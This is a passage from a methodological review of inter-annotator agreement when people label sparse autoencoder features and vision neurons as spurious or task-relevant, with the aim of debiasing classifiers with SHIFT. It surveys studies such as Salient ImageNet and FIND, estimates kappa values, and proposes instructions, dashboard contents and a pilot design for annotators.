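Examples from the main study show how that can happen. Liu and colleagues classified its features with the help of a language model and reviewed the results themselves. One feature is active on words about tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", a clear shift from one concept to a related one. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no apparent link. A third is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Liu and colleagues list it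 as a shift, reasoning that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings, but a stricter rater could reasonably call it a break.

### Agreement with a language model

Other studies compare human ratings with a language model's, usually to justify replacing the human raters with the model. Readers can easily mistake these figures for agreement between people.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of three human annotators with those of GPT-5-mini. For each of 30 features, the annotators and the model studied passages that activate the feature, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it, making 450 predictions each. The three annotators matched the model's predictions 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, which the paper reports as an average of 97.3%. The paper does not report how often the annotators matched one another.

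If all three annotators judged the same passages, any two of them agreed on at least 94% of the predictions. The second and third can have disagreed on at most 3.3% + 2.4% = 5.7%, the sum of their rates of disagreement with the model, and the other pairs on even less. With lower match rates, agreement between annotators could be much lower. Two people who each match a model on 75% of predictions may match each other on as few as 50%, because they can differ from it on different predictions.

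The study by Liu and colleagues gives both kinds of figure, so it can be used to check this reasoning. Its two raters matched the automated pass decisions on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, so they could have disagreed with each other on at most five features, and they disagreed on three.

The 94% match rate doesn't account for chance agreement, which depends on how many of the 15 passages activated each feature. Jin and colleagues also correlated each person's accuracy on the features with the model's, and the results were lower and more varied, at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. Most predictions were easy, so the match rate could be high even if views about which features were well explained were quite different.

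Written explanations may vary more than predictions do. A blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports that language models and people find similar explanations for SAE features, but this again compares people with models. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts wrote explanations after using Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and change the strength of features. These explanations scored 58%, against 82% for an AI agent and 84% for EleutherAI's standard software. The post treats this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many are fragmented or have several meanings. If so, two experts could easily describe different parts of the same feature, but the experiment did not test that.

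### The closest evidence on relevance

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring agreement on task relevance in *Less is Enough*. To create better training data, they had GPT-4o-mini list the SAE features that matter for a task, such as detecting toxic text. They then identified which of those features the existing training examples never activated, and used a language model to write new examples to activate them.

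Two graduate-level annotators checked the list by independently labeling 100 of its features per task as relevant, irrelevant or unclear. Both chose "relevant" for 84% to 86% of the features. About 5% were counted as "unclear", which also includes features the annotators disagreed on.

These shares allow a rough estimate of kappa. If the remaining 10% or so are features that both people called irrelevant, observed agreement is at least 95% and kappa is at least about 0.77, even if every "unclear" feature was a disagreement. In that worst case, agreement on the rarer label, "irrelevant", would be about 0.80. With 100 features, the 95% interval for kappa extends about 0.2 in each direction.

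This result is encouraging for SHIFT because it suggests that two people can apply a notion of task relevance to SAE features fairly consistently. But SHIFT requires a quite different judgment. GPT-4o-mini had already selected the features as relevant, so the annotators were mostly confirming its choices and never saw the features it had rejected. Features are on a SHIFT list because they affect a classifier's decisions, and most of them may be unwanted.

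"Irrelevant" also means something different in the two cases. For example, a feature might be active on mentions of a religious group. Someone assembling training data for a toxicity detector has good reason to call it relevant, because the data should cover both abusive and harmless mentions of the group. An annotator using SHIFT on the finished detector would probably call the same feature spurious, because the detector should not treat a text as toxic just for mentioning a religion. Two people could therefore agree perfectly about which features are relevant to the training data and still disagree about which are spurious in the detector.

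*SAEBench* (2025) includes an automated version of SHIFT that replaces the human judge. It selects the features to ablate by how much they contribute to a probe (a simple classifier) trained to predict the spurious signal. The paper reports that human evaluation and a language-model judge both found the selected features interpretable and well aligned with the target concept. This supports the automatic selection but provides little evidence about judgments of relevance, because the researchers had named the spurious concept in advance.

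No published study appears to have had two or more people independently label the same SAE features as spurious or task-relevant for a classifier and then reported their agreement. The nearest results are these:

| Study | Raters | Features | Judgment | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, crowd ratings | Number not given | Six groups of features and neurons | Interpretability, 0 to 100 | Not reported |
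| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 and 7 | 150 and 192 | Interpretable: yes, maybe or no | Apparently one rater per feature |
| Paulo and Belrose | 2 | 40 | Which passage is the intruder | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 40 | Plausibility of a description | Kappa of 0.826 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 40 | Relation between input and output | Kappa of 0.576 |
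| Jin and colleagues | 3 | 30 | Which passages activate the feature | Not reported; at least 94% by calculation |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 100 per task | Relevance to a task | Kappa of at least about 0.77 by calculation |

### Why agreement on interpretability does not carry over

The 0.826 is not an estimate of agreement for SHIFT, even though the raters were experienced and the features came from the same kind of SAE. Two people can agree on a feature's description and disagree on its relevance, or the reverse, so the level of agreement on one doesn't put an upper or lower limit on the other.

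The tasks with the highest agreement also have correct answers, which researchers can check by running the model to see whether a passage activates a feature. In the intruder task, two people who are good at spotting patterns will agree because they are both right. There is no such test for relevance, which depends on what the developers want.

Dashboards show both a feature's input and its output, and annotators who label relevance also have to decide which counts. Raters of plausibility can avoid this choice. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 215 features they could describe well by both input and output, 70.7% do not express the same concept in the two. One feature is active on words for currencies and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Two raters can easily agree that this description is plausible. They may disagree about relevance if the feature belongs to a classifier meant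 to recognize financial news, and most of the financial stories in its training data happen to come from abroad. An annotator who goes by the input will call the feature task-relevant, because currencies are a financial subject. One who goes by the output may call it spurious, because it carries information about foreign countries.

For this reason, the kappa of 0.576 is probably a better guide than the 0.826 to agreement on difficult relevance labels. Annotators classifying the relation between input and output must decide whether a connection is strong enough to count, and annotators judging a feature's relevance to a task must decide something similar. The comparison is loose because the input-output judgment had three possible labels and involved no classifier.

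Even if relevance were as easy to judge as plausibility, the prevalence effect would change kappa. The published figures imply that the raters in the plausibility study split their verdicts roughly 70 to 30. Two raters would agree 92.5% of the time if each independently reached the correct verdict about 96% of the time. At that accuracy, kappa would be about 0.77 on a list with Pythia's share of spurious features and about 0.58 on one with Gemma's.

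The rating studies are more useful for identifying possible sources of disagreement in SHIFT. People seem to be good at seeing what activates a clear feature, and the *Bias in Bios* features were the clearest that Marks and colleagues tested. If two annotators labeled those features differently, more of the differences would probably come from their views about what a profession classifier may use than from misreading the dashboards. Misreading would be a much more likely cause for random features, which had a mean interpretability score of 52.8.

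## What crowd workers' labels of vision features as core or spurious show

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers whether neurons in an image classifier respond to the object the classifier should recognize or to something that merely appears with it. Five workers judged each case, and the majority answer became the label. A follow-up brought the total to 5,000 cases. The workers judged neurons rather than SAE features, but no other large study is as close to SHIFT's inspection step. The papers that introduced and extended the labels don't appear to report how often the workers agreed.

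### The labeling task

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "ostrich" and "seatbelt". Singla and Feizi used a version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, whose training had made it resistant to small deliberate changes in its input. Neurons in such models are easier to interpret than in ordinary ones. The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activations. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is therefore

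$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation on images that the model assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave them 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron.

In this study, a visual feature is core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, like fingers in pictures of a Band-Aid. To label a neuron's feature for a class, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, used a display much like an SAE dashboard. It showed the five images of that class that most activated the neuron, heatmaps with the relevant region in red, and altered images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responds to. The display also included the class's name and definition, Wikipedia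 links and three example photographs.

Each worker decided whether the red region was on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background. The instructions explained, for example, that a cat's whiskers are part of the cat but a baby is not part of a bassinet. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to write a reason. If at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background", the pair counted as spurious.

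Singla and Feizi accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, and they rejected short or generic reasons. They paid 10 cents per task, which they estimated at about $8 an hour, so a typical task took around 45 seconds.

The workers labeled 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) then repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes with 137 workers, who completed an average of 140 tasks each. The paper reports 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs for all of ImageNet, two more spurious pairs than the sum of the two rounds' counts.

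In an earlier study, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) asked a similar question without heatmaps. They refitted the last layer of ImageNet classifiers so that each class depended on only 20 to 30 neurons. They then showed annotators three strongly activating images from each of two classes and asked whether all the images shared a pattern. Annotators who saw a pattern described it and marked, for each class, whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings.

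Singla and Feizi object that images can have several things in common, so without a highlighted region annotators may not pick the one that activates the neuron. Wong and colleagues anticipated this problem and used images from two classes because images from different classes share fewer irrelevant patterns. Wong and colleagues' main results show how often annotators found a pattern and called it spurious, but not how often two annotators gave the same answer.

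### What the validation study measured

The workers saw only five images per pair, but the researchers wanted to use the labels on far more images. They planned to mark core and spurious regions automatically by applying each neuron's label to whatever its heatmap highlights, which works only if the neuron responds to the same thing across images.

To check whether a neuron responds to the same visual attribute across images, Singla and colleagues took the 260 images of each class that activated the neuron most, about a fifth of the class. From these they picked the five with the lowest activation and ten others at random. They showed workers all 15 in three panels, sorted by activation, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same attribute. Five workers answered for each class-neuron pair. Workers judged the focus consistent for 96.48% of core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% of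 spurious pairs (547 of 630).

These percentages measure whether a label can be extended to more images, assuming that it was right for the first five. They don't measure agreement about the labels themselves, because the workers in this study did not have to say whether anything was core or spurious. A worker who thought a neuron had the wrong label could still answer that its focus stayed the same.

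They don't measure agreement among the validating workers either, because a pair could pass without a unanimous vote. The main text says a majority was enough, but an appendix says at least four of the five workers had to approve.

Spurious pairs failed almost four times as often as core pairs. This is probably partly because an object's parts are visible in most photographs of it, while a particular background or companion object may be missing from many. Even a correctly labeled spurious neuron could then have nothing consistent to highlight in the weaker images. This would help explain why 95% of Singla and Feizi's 160 spurious pairs passed an earlier validation that used only the top 65 images per class, although that test was also less demanding in other ways.

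Some of the failed neurons may also have been unclear from the start, which might have divided the workers who labeled them. Comparing the original votes on the 83 spurious pairs that failed with the votes on those that passed would help test this. When Singla and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on spurious information, they cautiously treated everything outside the core region as spurious instead of using the regions that the spurious neurons highlighted.

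### What a majority label hides

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, describe a website that shows all five workers' answers for each of the 5,000 pairs. They print one set in full, for a neuron that is important for the class "Alpine ibex", a wild mountain goat:

| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The ibex's leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The background, though the main object is the ibex |
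| Background | 5 | The mountain behind the ibex |
| Main object | 3 | The ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

The five workers split 3–2, so only four of their ten possible pairs agree, but the official label is "spurious", the same as it would be after a unanimous vote. One fewer spurious vote would have made the neuron core. The workers chose from three options, and on those only two of the ten pairs agree and no option has a majority. "Spurious" won because the researchers combined two of the options, and workers described the mountain under both.

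The workers in this vote seem to have agreed that a mountain is not part of an ibex, but they disagreed about what the red region covered. They therefore disagreed about what the neuron responds to, even though they had a heatmap and a definition of the class.

Workers can also vote unanimously when some of them are unsure. For Salient ImageNet's *feature 1127*, all five workers chose "main object" for the class "bison", but their confidence ratings were 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The two least confident workers noted that the red area also covered the animal's surroundings. The average confidence was 3.4, lower than the 4.0 for the divided vote on the ibex. Singla and colleagues list the same neuron as spurious for "water buffalo".

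Other unanimous votes look more reliable. Every worker labeled Salient ImageNet's *feature 110* core for "crayfish" with a confidence rating of at least 4. All five workers who judged a neuron for "ostrich" on the Salient ImageNet website chose "main object", although one located its focus on the head and neck and another on the lower part of the beak. Both are parts of an ostrich, so the difference didn't affect the label.

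Neither a handful of examples nor the totals can show how often the votes were split. The 4,370 core and 630 spurious labels could have come from all unanimous votes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 1, or from all 3-to-2 votes, with a kappa of −0.23. If every core vote were unanimous and every spurious vote were 3 to 2, two workers would agree 92% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.46 because spurious labels are rare. When one worker called a neuron spurious, another would do so only half the time.

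The actual agreement figure should be easy to calculate, since the votes are public. It would be a useful benchmark because the workers chose between core and spurious, which is closer to the judgment SHIFT requires than rating whether a description is plausible.

Researchers should check the number of first-round answers before using them, because the reported figures don't match. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each. That is about 1,160 tasks, or one per pair, but five workers per pair should have produced 5,800. The second-round figures are consistent with five answers per pair.

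### How later studies used the labels

Wang and colleagues used the 630 spurious labels to sort the images in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious neurons. All 89 classifiers they tested were less accurate on the images with the weakest spurious cues, typically by 10% to 30%. Refitting the last layer of five models on such images reduced the gap to below 5% but lowered overall accuracy by 1% to 3%.

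This is good evidence that the neurons detect things that many classifiers use. It is weaker evidence that the workers' labels are correct, because accuracy would also fall on images that lacked a core feature. If workers had mistakenly labeled a neuron for the ibex's horns as spurious, classifiers would probably still do worse on images where the horns were hidden.

In 15.7% of the classes with a spurious neuron, the gap was reversed. Models recognized car wheels less often when the body of the car was prominent, presumably because they chose one of ImageNet's car classes instead. Many of the images with the strongest spurious cues in such classes contained several objects, so the images' labels sometimes contributed to the lower accuracy.

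Moayeri, Singla and Feizi built the Hard ImageNet dataset by collecting object outlines for 15 classes with especially strong spurious cues. Neuhaus (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a narrower test, which counts a spurious feature as harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent. A bird feeder would be harmful if the classifier predicted a bird from an image that showed only the feeder.

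Neither project establishes whether the original workers agreed, but the test for harm could make some disagreements less important. Researchers could give the classifier images of mountains without any animals and see whether it predicts an Alpine ibex. This would show whether mountains alone can mislead the classifier, though not which workers had read the heatmap correctly.

### How the task differs from SHIFT

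Only about 13% of the ImageNet pairs were spurious, compared with 82% and 93% of the features in the two SHIFT experiments. The main reason is probably that Marks and colleagues designed their training data to mislead a classifier, while ImageNet's creators did not.

The 13% also depends on which neurons were selected. It covers only the most important neurons, and a longer list would probably have a higher share of spurious ones. Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, and they suggest that a thorough search may need more than five neurons per class.

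The workers also answered a more concrete question. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then labeled limbs spurious for the class "dog", since a dog without limbs is still recognizably a dog. The researchers switched to asking whether an attribute was part of the object, which made limbs core. Wong and colleagues likewise say they chose their definition because people can easily verify it.

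Annotators can look at a photograph to see whether a mountain is part of an ibex. A profession has no parts in this sense, so they can't tell from a biography whether maternity care should count as evidence that someone is a nurse. If the crowd workers' votes turned out to be mostly unanimous, they would probably overstate how much annotators would agree when labeling features for SHIFT.

Correctly judging whether a feature is part of an object is not enough to decide whether a classifier should use it. A flame is spurious by this definition because it is not part of a matchstick. But Singla and colleagues give an example where most of the matchstick is outside the picture and the flame leads the classifier to the right answer. They warn that removing every spurious feature could have unintended consequences. Someone using SHIFT decides whether to remove a feature each time they label one,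 which the crowd workers never had to do.

Each ImageNet label also applies to only one class. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. A neuron that probably responds to mountains is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". SHIFT, by contrast, removes a feature from the whole model. This distinction matters little when the only classes are professors and nurses. But with all 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*, two annotators might give a feature opposite labels because they had different occupations in mind.

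Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals that have no specific location in an image, "such as gender/race", because a heatmap cannot highlight them. This is particularly relevant to SHIFT because gender was the unwanted signal in its experiments. The problem is partly easier in text, where a dashboard can highlight the word "she". But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that some information about gender remained after they deleted names and pronouns, and that information is harder to highlight.

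Later work shows that the method can sometimes find such signals. Wang and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes blond from brown hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Some neurons had heatmaps that focused on faces instead of hair. The people in the most strongly activating images had similar skin color, and those in the least activating images had the opposite skin color, so the researchers concluded that the classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair. They could not have concluded this from the heatmaps without comparing the two sets of images. The crowd workers who labeled the ImageNet neurons saw only the five most strongly activating images.

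## Writing the instructions and choosing what annotators see

Singla and Feizi changed the label of a dog's limbs from spurious to core by rewording one question. Annotators of SAE features are probably just as sensitive to wording, because "spurious" has several reasonable definitions and dashboards don't show which one to use. Researchers can therefore avoid some disagreement by stating which definition they mean and giving every annotator the same evidence.

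### Four definitions applied to one feature

Suppose a classifier separates nurses from professors, and one of its features is active on words about caring for patients, such as "bedside" and "comforting". Suppose also that female nurses use these words more often than male nurses. The feature is invented, but real classifiers pick up similar mixtures of occupation and gender. *Social Norm Bias* (2021), a study of occupation classifiers for online biographies, lists "loves" and "romance" among the classifiers' gendered words, alongside "mother" and "sister".

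| A feature is spurious if | Label for the caring feature | What annotators need to know |
|---|---|---|
| it is not part of the class by definition | Relevant | What defines a nurse, and what the other classes are |
| the designer does not want the classifier to use it | Either | What the designer wants |
| its link to the label is unlikely to hold in new data | Either | Where the new data will come from |
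| using it would cause harm | Spurious | How its use affects male nurses |

Caring for patients is part of what nurses do, so the caring feature passes the first test easily. It would pass less easily if physicians were one of the classes, since they care for patients too. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* makes a similar point about an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a fish called a tench. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers.

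A definition based on new data is incomplete unless it specifies which data, because no correlation holds in every possible dataset. *The Pragmatic Frames* finds that researchers rarely specify where they expect a correlation to hold. The caring feature would keep working on biographies of hospital nurses and historians, but it might fail on professors of medicine who also treat patients. The great advantage of this definition is that researchers can test whether the labels were right once they have the new data.

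Harm is harder to judge from a dashboard. De-Arteaga and colleagues were concerned with allocation harms, which arise when a system distributes opportunities unfairly. For example, a recruiting site might overlook male nurses because their biographies contain fewer words about caring. An annotator would need to know how often the feature is active for male and female nurses to see this risk, but ordinary dashboards don't include that comparison.

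The designer's wishes are the best basis for SHIFT labels, because SHIFT is meant to remove signals that nobody intended. On its own, though, this definition gives annotators the least guidance of the four. Annotators who don't know the designer's wishes will substitute their own, so the designer has to write those wishes down, including any concerns about harm or new data. The written wishes matter for features like the caring one, but not for a feature for "RN", which would be relevant under all four definitions.

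Annotators can agree closely when they have a definition and simple material. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had two people judge whether words that strongly predicted the sentiment or toxicity of short texts were genuine or spurious. A word was genuine if one would expect it to help determine the label, all else being equal. For a positive movie review, "wonderful" is genuine and "Spielberg" is spurious. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words, without correcting for chance, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. A single word is much easier to interpret than an SAE feature, but the annotators seem to have had more trouble with unfamiliar words than with the definition.

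### Why borderline features need their own rule

An experiment in *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) shows what happens when instructions don't say how to label borderline features. The method resembles SHIFT but doesn't use SAEs. People inspect the 30 features of a small text classifier, and the researchers disable the features that seem irrelevant. One classifier was trained on *Bias in Bios* to distinguish surgeons from nurses. For each feature, ten crowd workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it and chose "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either". The instructions firmly told them not to treat gender words as a sign of either occupation. The researchers disabled a feature unless a majority chose the occupation it supported in the classifier.

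The researchers disabled an average of 11.33 features based on the workers' answers, and a measure of the gap in false negatives between men and women fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But most workers kept features with phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". These answers were reasonable, because the phrases mention both job and gender, and workers who had only been warned about gender words would not know how to label such features.

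The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature with gender words in its prominent phrases, whatever else those phrases contained. The gender gaps narrowed further, but F1, a measure of accuracy, fell slightly from 0.950 to 0.933.

The stricter rule made a larger difference for a classifier of abusive language. The crowd's answers removed 12 of 30 features on average, while the strict rule removed 18. The two sets of labels must therefore differ on at least six features per classifier, which limits observed agreement to 80% and kappa to about 0.62. Using the crowd's labels increased gender bias, while using the strict ones reduced it on all but one measure but lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

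The annotators changed along with the rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, but it does show that the choice affects the finished classifier. A designer who wants to minimize gender bias and one who wants to preserve accuracy should give annotators different rules, and neither should leave annotators to guess the goal.

### Descriptions that miss the grammar

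A clear rule does not help annotators who have misunderstood the feature. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, some crowd raters wrote descriptions like "text about politics" and missed grammatical patterns like plural nouns. They made this error even though the interface shaded active tokens in blue, with darker shades for stronger activation.

Describing a feature by the surrounding text instead of the words that activate it can reverse its relevance label. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns, mostly in academic prose. An annotator who calls it "academic writing" will keep it in a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors, while one who notices the plurals will remove it.

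People notice grammar when they are looking for it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* lists the 15 most common descriptions that Marks and colleagues wrote for their own features. All but "she" and "he" are about grammar, and those 13 descriptions cover 307 of the 722 features. Many of the features probably came from the researchers' experiments on subject-verb agreement, so the researchers had a reason to think about grammar that the crowd raters did not have.

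Marks and colleagues suggest that future work test other instructions. Two later studies used wording that might help, although neither compared people's labels under different wordings. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorted features into five types. A feature was "semantic" if its tokens shared a meaning, "syntactic" if they shared a grammatical role, "lexical" if they shared a surface form, such as a suffix, and "prediction" if the feature tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. The fifth type was "other".

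Two graduate students in computational linguistics sorted 500 features, with 14% disagreement and a kappa of 0.81. Kappa was 0.83 for syntactic features but 0.58 for the "other" category. It is unclear whether the paper's figures compare the students with each other or with GPT-4, which had sorted the features first. Either way, grammatical features were no harder to agree on than the rest when grammar was one of the categories. The students' training may also have helped.

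*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes stricter instructions, written for a language model. The model gets ten examples that strongly activate a feature and must mark the ones that fit its explanation. A surface pattern, such as an exact word or local syntax, has to explain at least eight of the ten, and a concept at least six. The instructions also forbid "generic topical consistency" as an explanation. Human annotators could follow the same rules, and the examples they marked would show whether two people had noticed the same pattern.

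Annotators should check for a shared word, a shared grammatical role and a shared meaning, and choose the narrowest description that covers nearly all the examples. It would be a mistake to tell them only to prefer grammatical descriptions. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an automated method had labeled "third-person singular verbs" but that is actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles.

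### What to put on the display

Raters can make mistakes even with a detailed dashboard. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw each feature's 20 strongest examples, its approximate effects on the output, and the earlier tokens that contributed to it. The researchers still expected raters to interpret some features overconfidently and to miss some abstract ones.

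**The range of activations.** An annotator who sees only the strongest examples may describe a feature too narrowly. The top examples of the caring feature might all come from hospitals, while weaker ones describe mothers looking after children. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that crowd evaluations of vision networks are unreliable when they cover only the strongest inputs. In their study, two people rated each of 90 inputs per neuron. The paper suggests that explanation methods that focus on the strongest inputs did worse because their explanations were too specific to describe weaker activations.

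Ninety examples per feature would be too many for most annotators. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, characterized each SAE feature with fifteen examples, made up of the ten strongest and five more sampled with a preference for higher activation. A SHIFT dashboard could use the same mixture, perhaps with a few more of the weaker examples.

**Similar text that does not activate the feature.** Examples that activate a feature can't show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts that resembled each feature's examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of their new texts. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples,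 compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore does not explain most of the failures.

For relevance labels, the most useful comparison would be between examples that differ in only one respect. If a feature that seems to represent caring is active on "She comforted her patients" but not on "He comforted his patients", an annotator has good reason to call it spurious. An annotator who saw only the activating examples might think the feature was about nursing.

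Unless a feature's activating tokens are highlighted, annotators have to guess which part of a passage matters. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "utmost care, respect, or seriousness". The feature always activates most strongly on "utmost", and "care" is one of the nouns that follow. An annotator who saw only whole passages might keep this feature in a nurse classifier because of the word "care".

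Marks and colleagues used examples from The Pile, a large collection of general text, so they needed no further biographies. General text shows what else a feature responds to, but it may contain few passages like those the classifier will read. For example, a feature related to caring might respond mostly to passages about pets in general web text and to passages about patients in biographies. If gender and profession always vary together in the task text, as they do in the ambiguous biographies, annotators can't tell from it which one a feature responds to. Showing annotators both kinds of text in separate panels would avoid both problems.

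**Effects of ablation.** An annotator who sees only the inputs, without the output tokens that ablation affects most, would not see whether the caring feature promotes "her" and "mother". However, next-word predictions are only indirect evidence about a classifier, which applies its own linear layer to the model's activations. A SHIFT dashboard should also show how ablation affects the classifier, such as how far it moves the score from "nurse" toward "professor".

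Researchers should hide any automated explanation until the annotators have finished. Two people who read the same explanation before looking at the examples may agree because of it, and it could be wrong. *SAEExplainer* found that Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, a description so broad that texts written to match it did not activate the feature at all. The feature concerns the Dart programming language.

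### How much display choices change scores

The best measurements of these effects come from automated scoring, where a language model explains a feature and another model uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied one part of this process at a time. For each variation they computed an intraclass correlation, which is high if features keep their scores. The results for detection, the most stable of their four scores, were:

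| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that wrote the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The phrasing of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The choice of examples mattered far more than the phrasing. Some of the effect of changing the source text is legitimate, since a feature may behave differently in computer code than in encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between The Pile and C4, which are both general collections, and which examples are randomly drawn should not matter at all.

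None of these scores came from people, and none concerned relevance. The explanations stayed similar by automated measures even when their scores changed a lot, so labels that depend on a feature's general meaning may vary less than the scores did. The results are still a good reason to show every annotator the same examples, since two people may otherwise disagree because they saw different evidence. Researchers could also have annotators relabel some features using a new draw of examples, to find out whether the labels depend on which examples are shown.

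Minor rewording seems to matter less, at least for language models. In *SAEVerbalizer*, replacing a general instruction with one that mentioned SAE features changed each of three accuracy scores by about one percentage point. However, those prompts all described the same task, whereas the four definitions of "spurious" require different judgments.

### Answer formats

If annotators can choose only "spurious" or "relevant", researchers can't tell a guess from a confident answer. The usual solution is to add a third option, like the "Maybe" in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, but researchers then have to decide what to do with the features that receive it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled features when most workers chose "it could be either". When Marks and colleagues could not interpret a Gemma feature, they left it in the classifier. Annotators who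 don't know whether these features will be kept or disabled may use the third option differently, for example as a cautious way to keep a feature.

A single "cannot tell" option covers two problems. An annotator may not understand the feature, or may understand it but find that the instructions don't settle its label. Better examples could help with the first problem, but the second requires better instructions. In their released annotations, Marks and colleagues wrote "not sure if spurious" beside one feature for plural nouns, and a reader can't tell whether they doubted the grammatical pattern or its importance.

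A graded scale preserves more information. In an earlier experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues showed workers word clouds for features of a restaurant-review classifier and asked whether each was "mostly" or "partially" positive or negative, or neither. They scored each answer from −2 to 2 by how well it matched the classifier's use of the feature, then averaged the scores from ten workers. Disabling the ten lowest-scoring features slightly improved the classifier, while disabling higher-scoring ones was more harmful, so the averages were good enough to rank features. On a second task with four product categories, however, disabling the lowest-scoring group slightly reduced performance.

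SHIFT requires a yes-or-no decision, so a scale needs a threshold. Applying one can reduce agreement only slightly. In the study by Liu and colleagues, kappa for the pass-or-fail verdicts was almost as high as weighted kappa on the full scale. The loss could be much larger with more borderline features than their deliberately varied sample probably contained.

For SHIFT, the most practical format is probably two labels, two separate "cannot tell" options, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The labels determine which features to ablate, and the confidence ratings show which disagreements involved a guess. A relevance scale is more useful when researchers haven't decided how many features they are willing to remove. In that case, they should set the threshold before they see how the scores affect agreement.

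### A model instruction sheet and a pilot round

For the nurse-or-professor classifier, a short instruction sheet might read as follows:

1. The classifier should recognize a person's profession. It may use evidence about work, training and workplaces. It must not use evidence about gender, even where that evidence is accurate.
2. Look at the highlighted tokens in all the examples. Check whether they share a word, a grammatical role or a meaning. A shared topic is not enough.
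3. Describe the pattern in one sentence and mark the examples that fit.
4. Choose "relevant" if the pattern is evidence of profession. Choose "spurious" if it is evidence of gender or of neither.
5. Caring for patients counts as work. If a feature responds to both work and gender, compare the paired examples. Choose "spurious" if changing "she" to "he" makes it inactive, and "relevant" if it stays active.
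6. If you cannot choose, answer either "I don't understand this feature" or "I understand it, but the rules don't settle it". We will leave these features in the classifier.
7. Rate your confidence from 1 to 5. Work alone, and don't look the feature up.

The fifth instruction is a policy choice. A designer who cares more about gender bias than accuracy could replace it with Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' strict rule of removing every feature with prominent gender words.

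In a SHIFT pilot before the main round, two annotators should try the sheet on about 30 features, including a few obvious ones such as "she" and "RN". If they disagree about "she", they have probably misunderstood the task. Tian and colleagues used similar controls in their human evaluation, mixing in real activating examples and texts written for unrelated features. On a four-step similarity scale, raters placed 96% of the real examples in the top two categories and all the unrelated texts in the bottom two.

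At this stage, the pattern of disagreements is more informative than kappa, because 30 features are too few to estimate kappa precisely. If the wording of the instructions is causing the disagreements, they should cluster on one kind of feature. Suppose 6 of the 30 features concern caregiving, and the annotators disagree about 5 features, 4 of them from this group. If disagreements fell at random, at least 4 of the 5 would land in the caregiving group in only about one pilot in 400. Researchers should sort the features into kinds before they look at the labels, because afterwards they could find something in common among almost any handful of disagreements.

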